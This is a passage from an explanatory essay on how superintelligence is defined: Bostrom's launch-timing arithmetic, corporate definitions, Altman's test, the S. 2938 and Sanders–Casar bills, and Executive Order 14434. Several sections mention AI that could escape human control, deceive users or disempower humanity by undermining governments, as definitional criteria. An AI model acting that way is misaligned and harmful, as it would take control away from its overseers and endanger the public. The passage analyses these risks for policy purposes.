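*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

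This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would be higher under these assumptions, not that such a risk would be acceptable. The table applies his method to several other cases, always comparing an immediate launch with never launching.

| Assumption about a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching still comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| People live another 1,400 years | 97% |
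| The same, but the treatments arrive nine years later | 96% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 as now | 77% |
| 1,400 years, but each year of life counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| People live another 60 years | 33% |

A nine-year wait for clinical trials hardly changes the answer, although about a fifth of the people now alive would die during it. The size of the cure and how much people value years in the distant future matter much more. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long, so later versions of his model give less weight to additional years.

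Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. In his models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn most about safety by studying the actual system. The plan works only if companies and governments are willing to pause then. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

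In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". In an online discussion of the paper, a reader worried that people would quote its calculations to argue for speed while ignoring the moral and practical problems it leaves out. The reply was that the paper examines one moral perspective, which might form part of a more plausible overall view. Bostrom is open about this restriction, but it excludes what his earlier work treated as the greatest harm of failure, the loss of all future generations.

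The case for haste also depends on superintelligence being the only way to cure ageing. Bostrom considers a scenario where people become confident that medicine will cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years without AGI. They could then spend 50 years making AI safer and face about the same risk of dying as they would by waiting ten years today. A narrow tool that slowed ageing would therefore be one of the best reasons to delay superintelligence.

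### Which benefits need a superintelligence?

A fair test is to ask for the least capable kind of AI that could deliver each benefit.

| Benefit | Least capable AI that might be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that bind a target | Narrow tools | RFdiffusion already does this |
| Saving scientists several hours a week | Today's general-purpose models | Scientists report this now |
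| Much cheaper software and office work | Today's models at lower prices | Computing costs are falling |
| Curing most infectious diseases and cancers eventually | Possibly none | Amodei expects people to make this progress within about a century |
| Doing so within ten years | Many copies of an AI as good as the best experts, with laboratories | AI would have to speed up the whole research process |
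| Stopping ageing | Unknown | Nobody knows what a cure would require |
| Delivering treatments in the poorest countries | None | Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s |

Amodei's forecast covers what human biologists would achieve on their own in 50 to 100 years. By his own account, powerful AI would bring the cures on his list sooner, but people would eventually find most of them without it. The difference in timing matters a great deal to someone who is ill today. Space settlement is similar, since people might build the automation it needs themselves, but more slowly.

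The case for needing a superintelligence is strongest for stopping ageing, but only because so little is known about how to do it. Even Kurzweil thought biotechnology such as genetic engineering might reverse ageing before nanobots could. Narrow AI is already contributing to the research. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model specialised in proteins. It redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, and in laboratory dishes the new versions raised markers of this change more than 50-fold, according to oskarpearson's *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. The result is promising, but it is far from showing that the proteins can extend life.

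#### Tools or a virtual biologist?

Aguirre prefers "Tool AI", which Keep the Future Human defines as a combination of narrow systems and general-purpose AI of about average human ability, under guaranteed control, that supports human decisions. His examples include research tools, coding assistants and capable agents with a limited range. He is cautious about anything more general because the same full AGI that could run a research hospital could also run a criminal gang, hacking and blackmailing thousands of victims at once. A program that only predicts protein shapes could not do that, though someone might still use it to design something harmful.

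Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that not only analyses data but also plans experiments, directs people and robots, and invents new methods of measurement. It could even build narrow tools like AlphaFold when it needed them. He is replying to people who see AI in biology mainly as a way to analyse data, and he agrees that poor experiments will limit what an AI can learn if analysis is all it can do. This is a good argument that general systems can go further, because the stages that slow research down today are mostly outside the reach of any one tool.

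A team of biologists with many narrow tools could also cover the whole process, so one system may not need to do everything. People would have to connect the parts, though, and would work more slowly. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists already combine general models, which they use for analysis, coding and writing, with specialised ones for predictions and data in their own fields. The choice between Aguirre's approach and Amodei's depends on how much time full automation would save and how much risk people would accept in return.

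#### Institutions and the pace of change

Hospitals, regulators and governments may affect that time as much as the choice of AI does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in what AI can do, and they call for institutional reform. The drug example supports their argument, because if regulators found a safe way to halve the time for trials and review, they would save four years, as much as instant discovery would.

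Amodei agrees that institutions cause delays, but thinks medicine has an advantage over technologies such as nuclear power because doctors generally use a drug once it works and is approved. He also expects AI to help improve clinical trials. Even so, he guesses that only about half of the health benefits of powerful AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Better-designed medicines can sometimes be easier to deliver. Malaria has been hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a health worker would have to reach each person only once with a vaccine that worked after one dose.

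## From 2023: how companies and governments define the word

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called *Governance of superintelligence*. Over the next two and a half years, other companies also made superintelligence a public goal:

- In June 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founding statement promised "one goal and one product".
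- In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence*.
- In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.
- In December 2025 Altman proposed a test for superintelligence on the Big Technology Podcast.

| Source | What a superintelligence does | Whom it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Far more than an AGI can do | AGI; a forecast in the same post mentions experts and a very large corporation |
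| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Helps each user achieve personal goals | Not stated in the essay; Zuckerberg told investors it would surpass human intelligence "in every way" |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Solves hard problems for people, mostly within particular fields | Not stated; a medical example uses doctors |
| Altman, December 2025 | Runs a country, a major company or a large laboratory | Any person, even one with AI's help |

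### What the companies measure

OpenAI's 2023 post describes superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", so a reader has to decide which humans and which work the company's charter means in its definition of AGI before asking what "dramatically" adds. The post also makes a more concrete forecast. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The comparison with a corporation measures the amount of work, so a million copies of an average office worker might meet that standard without any of them being especially clever.

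Safe Superintelligence announced in its founding statement that superintelligence was within reach, but did not say what would count as superintelligence. Outsiders therefore could not use the statement to tell whether the company had succeeded.

Meta has used the word in very different ways. In Zuckerberg's essay, a personal superintelligence helps people reach their goals, create things and be better friends. A good assistant could do all of this without surpassing anyone. On the day the essay came out, Zuckerberg gave investors the much stricter definition in the table. No machine could meet that definition if it is taken literally, because a machine cannot outplay a person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly.

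Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of such a system. Most fields have no scale on which to measure a factor of 1,000, but chess does. Stockfish's 768-point lead over the highest human rating corresponds to odds of about 83 to 1. Odds of 1,000 to 1 would take a lead of 1,200 points, so by this measure even Stockfish isn't 1,000 times better than the highest-rated human player.

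Microsoft's version of superintelligence is specialized rather than general. Suleyman wants systems that focus on particular problems, have limited independence and always serve people. Most researchers would call such a system narrow AI, however well it performed, and Erler and Müller would call it a domain-specific superintelligence.

Suleyman's main example is medicine. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved about 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. The physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, which is not how doctors usually handle their hardest cases.

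### Altman's test

Altman said on the podcast that AGI had more or less gone by without changing society much, and he wanted a clearer standard for what came next. He proposed a system that could do a better job than any person, even one using AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. He took the idea from chess, where for some years a person and a program together played better than the program alone, until programs became so strong that the person made the team worse.

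This is the most informative of the company definitions because it specifies the jobs and the person the AI is compared with. It also doesn't need a cut-off date like the one Genewein and colleagues set, because that person can use current AI.

However, the test has a logical problem. Suppose an AI makes the right decision 90 times out of 100. A president advised by the same AI overrules it ten times and is right in four of those cases, where the AI would have been right in seven. The president therefore makes only 87 good decisions. But a president who approved everything the AI suggested would match its 90. If "any person" includes someone this obedient, the AI can win only by being faster. The test works better if the person has to make some of the decisions, or has a weaker AI to help.

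Nobody could run the test fairly either, because a country cannot have two governments at once to compare, and people disagree about what a good president should achieve. The US Constitution also requires a president to be a natural-born citizen. Running a laboratory would be easier to test, since two laboratories could start with the same budget, but judging their discoveries might take decades.

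### Is the word marketing?

Critics argue that companies talk about superintelligence because it attracts money and attention. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a broad version of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They consider "artificial intelligence" itself a marketing term and think promises of utopia and warnings of doom both make ordinary software seem more powerful than it is.

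There is some evidence that companies use the word to attract investors and staff. Investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product on sale and had not defined the one it was building. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, while offering AI researchers very large pay packages. A company trying to recruit people who could work anywhere has an obvious reason to give its project a grand name.

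The usual reply is that the idea is much older than the products. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, when he had no product to sell, and Bostrom wrote his definition almost two decades before OpenAI existed. Some of the people who take superintelligence most seriously want to stop companies from building it. OpenAI also said in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, which would be an odd way to market a product. Bender and Hanna would answer that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

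The reply defends the concept better than the companies' use of the word. A claim that is more than advertising should be possible to prove wrong. Altman's test could do that, at least in principle. But Meta could describe almost any popular assistant as a personal superintelligence, and Safe Superintelligence has left itself free to decide later what the word means.

### S. 2938: a definition for a testing programme

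On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate as bill S. 2938. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all three of these characteristics:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" while pursuing broad objectives.
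2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It could potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly escape human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill's performance requirement is lower than Bostrom's. A machine that only equals people in most domains would meet it, and the bill doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or an expert. The other requirements, which concern independence and self-modification, make the definition narrower. Bostrom left these out because they describe how a machine behaves and what it can do to itself rather than how intelligent it is.

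Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could avoid the definition by switching off a model's long-term memory before an inspection and switching it back on afterwards. But "easily" has no definition. Removing a setting takes minutes, while further training might take a month and cost millions of dollars, which a large company could manage easily but most people could not.

These ambiguities would cause more trouble if the bill banned superintelligence. Instead, its duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers above the threshold would have to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over materials on request, possibly including the model itself. Any that refused would face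 a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The number of operations is a poor measure of intelligence, since better programs can achieve the same ability with less computing, but a company can calculate it before training starts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the energy secretary to propose a replacement, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. The definition of superintelligence appears mainly in the programme's research tasks. Officials would assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent and suggest ways to prevent or manage this, including "potential nationalization". They could test a model without first proving that it was a superintelligence.

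### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

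The introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to researchers' definitions. "Essentially all" permits small gaps, as Bostrom's "virtually all" does, and "significantly" requires a clear lead. "All humans" could mean every individual, the standard Morris and colleagues set for their highest level, or everyone working together, which is closer to Aguirre's definition.

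A petition can leave this open because nobody can be punished for breaking it. The text also sets two conditions for lifting the ban without specifying how many scientists make a consensus or how the public would show its support. Legislators would have to settle all of this to turn the statement into law.

### A ban that begins at human level

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it came amid calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced AI development.

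In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as a superintelligence if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify it so that they did. The second is that it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

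The performance test describes what most researchers call AGI. This bill would ban an AI that did every kind of mental work exactly as well as an average adult. Such an AI would be an AGI under the Singapore glossary but would fall far short of Bostrom's superintelligence. The bill would even ban a perfect software copy of an ordinary person, since the copy would match human performance by definition.

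"A broad range" may also be a lower standard than the "most domains or tasks" in S. 2938. If there were 100 kinds of mental work, a machine that matched people at 40 of them would cover a broad range, but not most of them. S. 2938 also requires independence and the potential for self-modification, which the performance test here does not.

One reason to start a ban at this level is that Good's intelligence explosion could begin with a machine that only equals its designers, so a ban that covered only machines far above them might come too late. Another is that it is easier to check whether a machine matches people than to measure how far it exceeds them. But these are arguments for banning AGI, and a voter who heard only the bill's name would not know that it would ban AGI.

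The rest of the bill suggests that its sponsors had more capable systems in mind. It would pause advanced AI development until the new department had set up rules and a way to review models, after which companies could presumably continue. A temporary pause makes sense only if the permanent ban does not cover all advanced systems. If "a broad range" included today's best general models, there would be little left to review. Sanders and Casar may therefore read the phrase as "nearly everything", but a judge would have to rely on the wording of the law.

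#### Defining superintelligence by danger

The disempowerment test measures what a machine could do to people, which depends only partly on its intelligence. An AI that runs a country's power stations and military communications could do far more to disempower people than an identical copy that answers questions on a computer with no internet connection. If "capabilities" includes access and authority, only the AI running those systems might be a superintelligence. If it means ability alone, regulators would have to judge what the isolated copy could do if it were connected to everything.

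The test could also include a fairly narrow machine. An AI that excelled at hacking, persuasion and military planning might be able to overthrow a government even if it could not write a poem or design a bridge. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had recommended watching particular abilities for this reason. A rule based on danger fits the sponsors' worries better than a rule based on versatility.

This definition's weakness is that nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. An inspector can measure whether a model finds security flaws or deceives its users, but can't let it try to take over a country. "Undermining" also covers much more than "overthrowing". A program that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

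The wording matters because the penalties are severe. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But superintelligence would be harder to identify than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, because experts could disagree about whether 40 kinds of work are a broad range.

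### Executive Order 14434

By contrast, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", six days later, on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where it applies, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

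Trump had introduced the name at the United Nations about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order cites no other consultation.

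The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, without claiming that every AI system has become smarter than people. The legal definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into models, and use the models to work out options.

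That definition doesn't require a machine to perform well. A spam filter that misses half the spam still makes predictions, and Stockfish makes decisions on a virtual chessboard, so the government's term "Super Intelligence" covers both. The order's explanation, as Giella quotes it, is based only on "today's frontier systems," which it credits with doing more than imitating parts of human intelligence. Yet the order gives the new name to every system in the legal category, including programs that are decades old.

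Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Politico reported that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, defended the name to Giella as a recognition of where the technology is heading. But such a name does not describe what AI can do now, and the difference between current AI and superintelligence matters because some people want to ban the latter.

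#### What the order changes in law

The order changes very little in law for now. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them. Agencies must use the new term only in material such as letters, websites and reports, and only as far as the law permits. The order gives them no deadline to make the change.

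It did give Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence. The proposal also has to consider changes to existing laws that mention AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Wiley expects the proposal to draw on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he argued against new international structures that might hold back innovation. On the same day, Sanders and Casar proposed making it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

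No proposed definition appears to have been public by 6 December, eight days after the deadline, and Giella was still giving the existing legal definition that day. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the president, not to publish it. His proposal will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

Congress could keep the present definition and change only the name, which would leave the law's coverage unchanged. If Congress dropped the old term and limited the new one to machines that outperform people, laws that now cover ordinary AI might stop applying to it. A law on AI research, for example, could stop covering most of the systems it was written for.

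#### Two vocabularies

The new name spread quickly but unevenly. The day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, retitled its AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". NASA renamed an explainer from 2024 *What is Super Intelligence?* and added a note about the order. On 2 October the government site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits recorded that by 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI".

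Some officials applied the name retroactively. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the name existed, but does not change the title of "America's AI Action Plan". The terms also appear together. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, and that half of the 12 projects from one of its offices had "AI" in their names.

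The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. The day after Trump signed it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Elon Musk adopted the new name with a joke, writing "Super Intelligence (fka AI)". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near the high standard of superintelligence. Trump has called people who keep using "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and in October he promised to ban the old term officially.

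Dickey points out that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. A company that sells software to a federal agency and to California could describe one product as SI in one contract and AI in the other. That is mostly a nuisance, but the confusion is worse when people discuss machines far above the human level. A warning in a federal report that "Super Intelligence may escape human control" could refer to a hypothetical machine or to a chatbot, and readers could take a headline about a "superintelligence ban" to mean a ban on ordinary software such as spam filters.

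### One model under four definitions

The table applies each political definition to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 and which is one of the most capable models available to the public. Only the executive order has official force, because the statement is a petition and neither bill is law.

| Text | Is GPT-6.2 Astra a superintelligence? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It makes predictions and recommendations for goals that people set |
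| Sanders and Casar's bill | Probably | It matches people at a broad range of tasks |
| S. 2938 | Probably not | It has not shown that it can improve itself independently |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | It does worse than people at some cognitive tasks |

The verdict under the executive order is certain, and a far weaker model would get the same one.

Whether Astra counts as superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill depends on which people and tasks count. Astra can write programs, translate, summarise documents and answer questions on many academic subjects at least as well as an average adult, which is a broad range of tasks by any ordinary reading. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that "human" should mean a skilled person, and that "domains" should mean basic abilities such as memory. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities in 2025.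 But the bill covers "domains or tasks", so a broad range of either would be enough. The disempowerment test adds little, because there is no public evidence that Astra could disempower humanity.

S. 2938 is harder to apply because a model must have all three characteristics. METR's 27-hour time horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas the bill refers to open-ended environments. Astra may match people in most domains if the comparison is with average adults. It falls short most clearly on independent self-modification, because people still choose the priorities when OpenAI uses its models for AI research. Astra therefore probably doesn't meet the definition, but the bill also includes models that could "potentially" have this capacity or could easily acquire it, and a determined official might argue that any good programming model could.

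Astra most clearly falls short of the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a machine to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In Sarah Wang's test, Astra judged research proposals too badly to meet that standard.

The Sanders and Casar bill combines the harshest penalties with a test that a model already on sale would probably pass. If its sponsors want to ban only machines far beyond people, they could borrow the statement's wording and specify the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and how far it must surpass them. If they want to stop AI at the human level, they could keep the test and call the bill a ban on AGI. Either way, the department would need something it could check before a company trained a model, such as the computing threshold in S. 2938, because nobody can test the intelligence of a model that does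 not exist yet.
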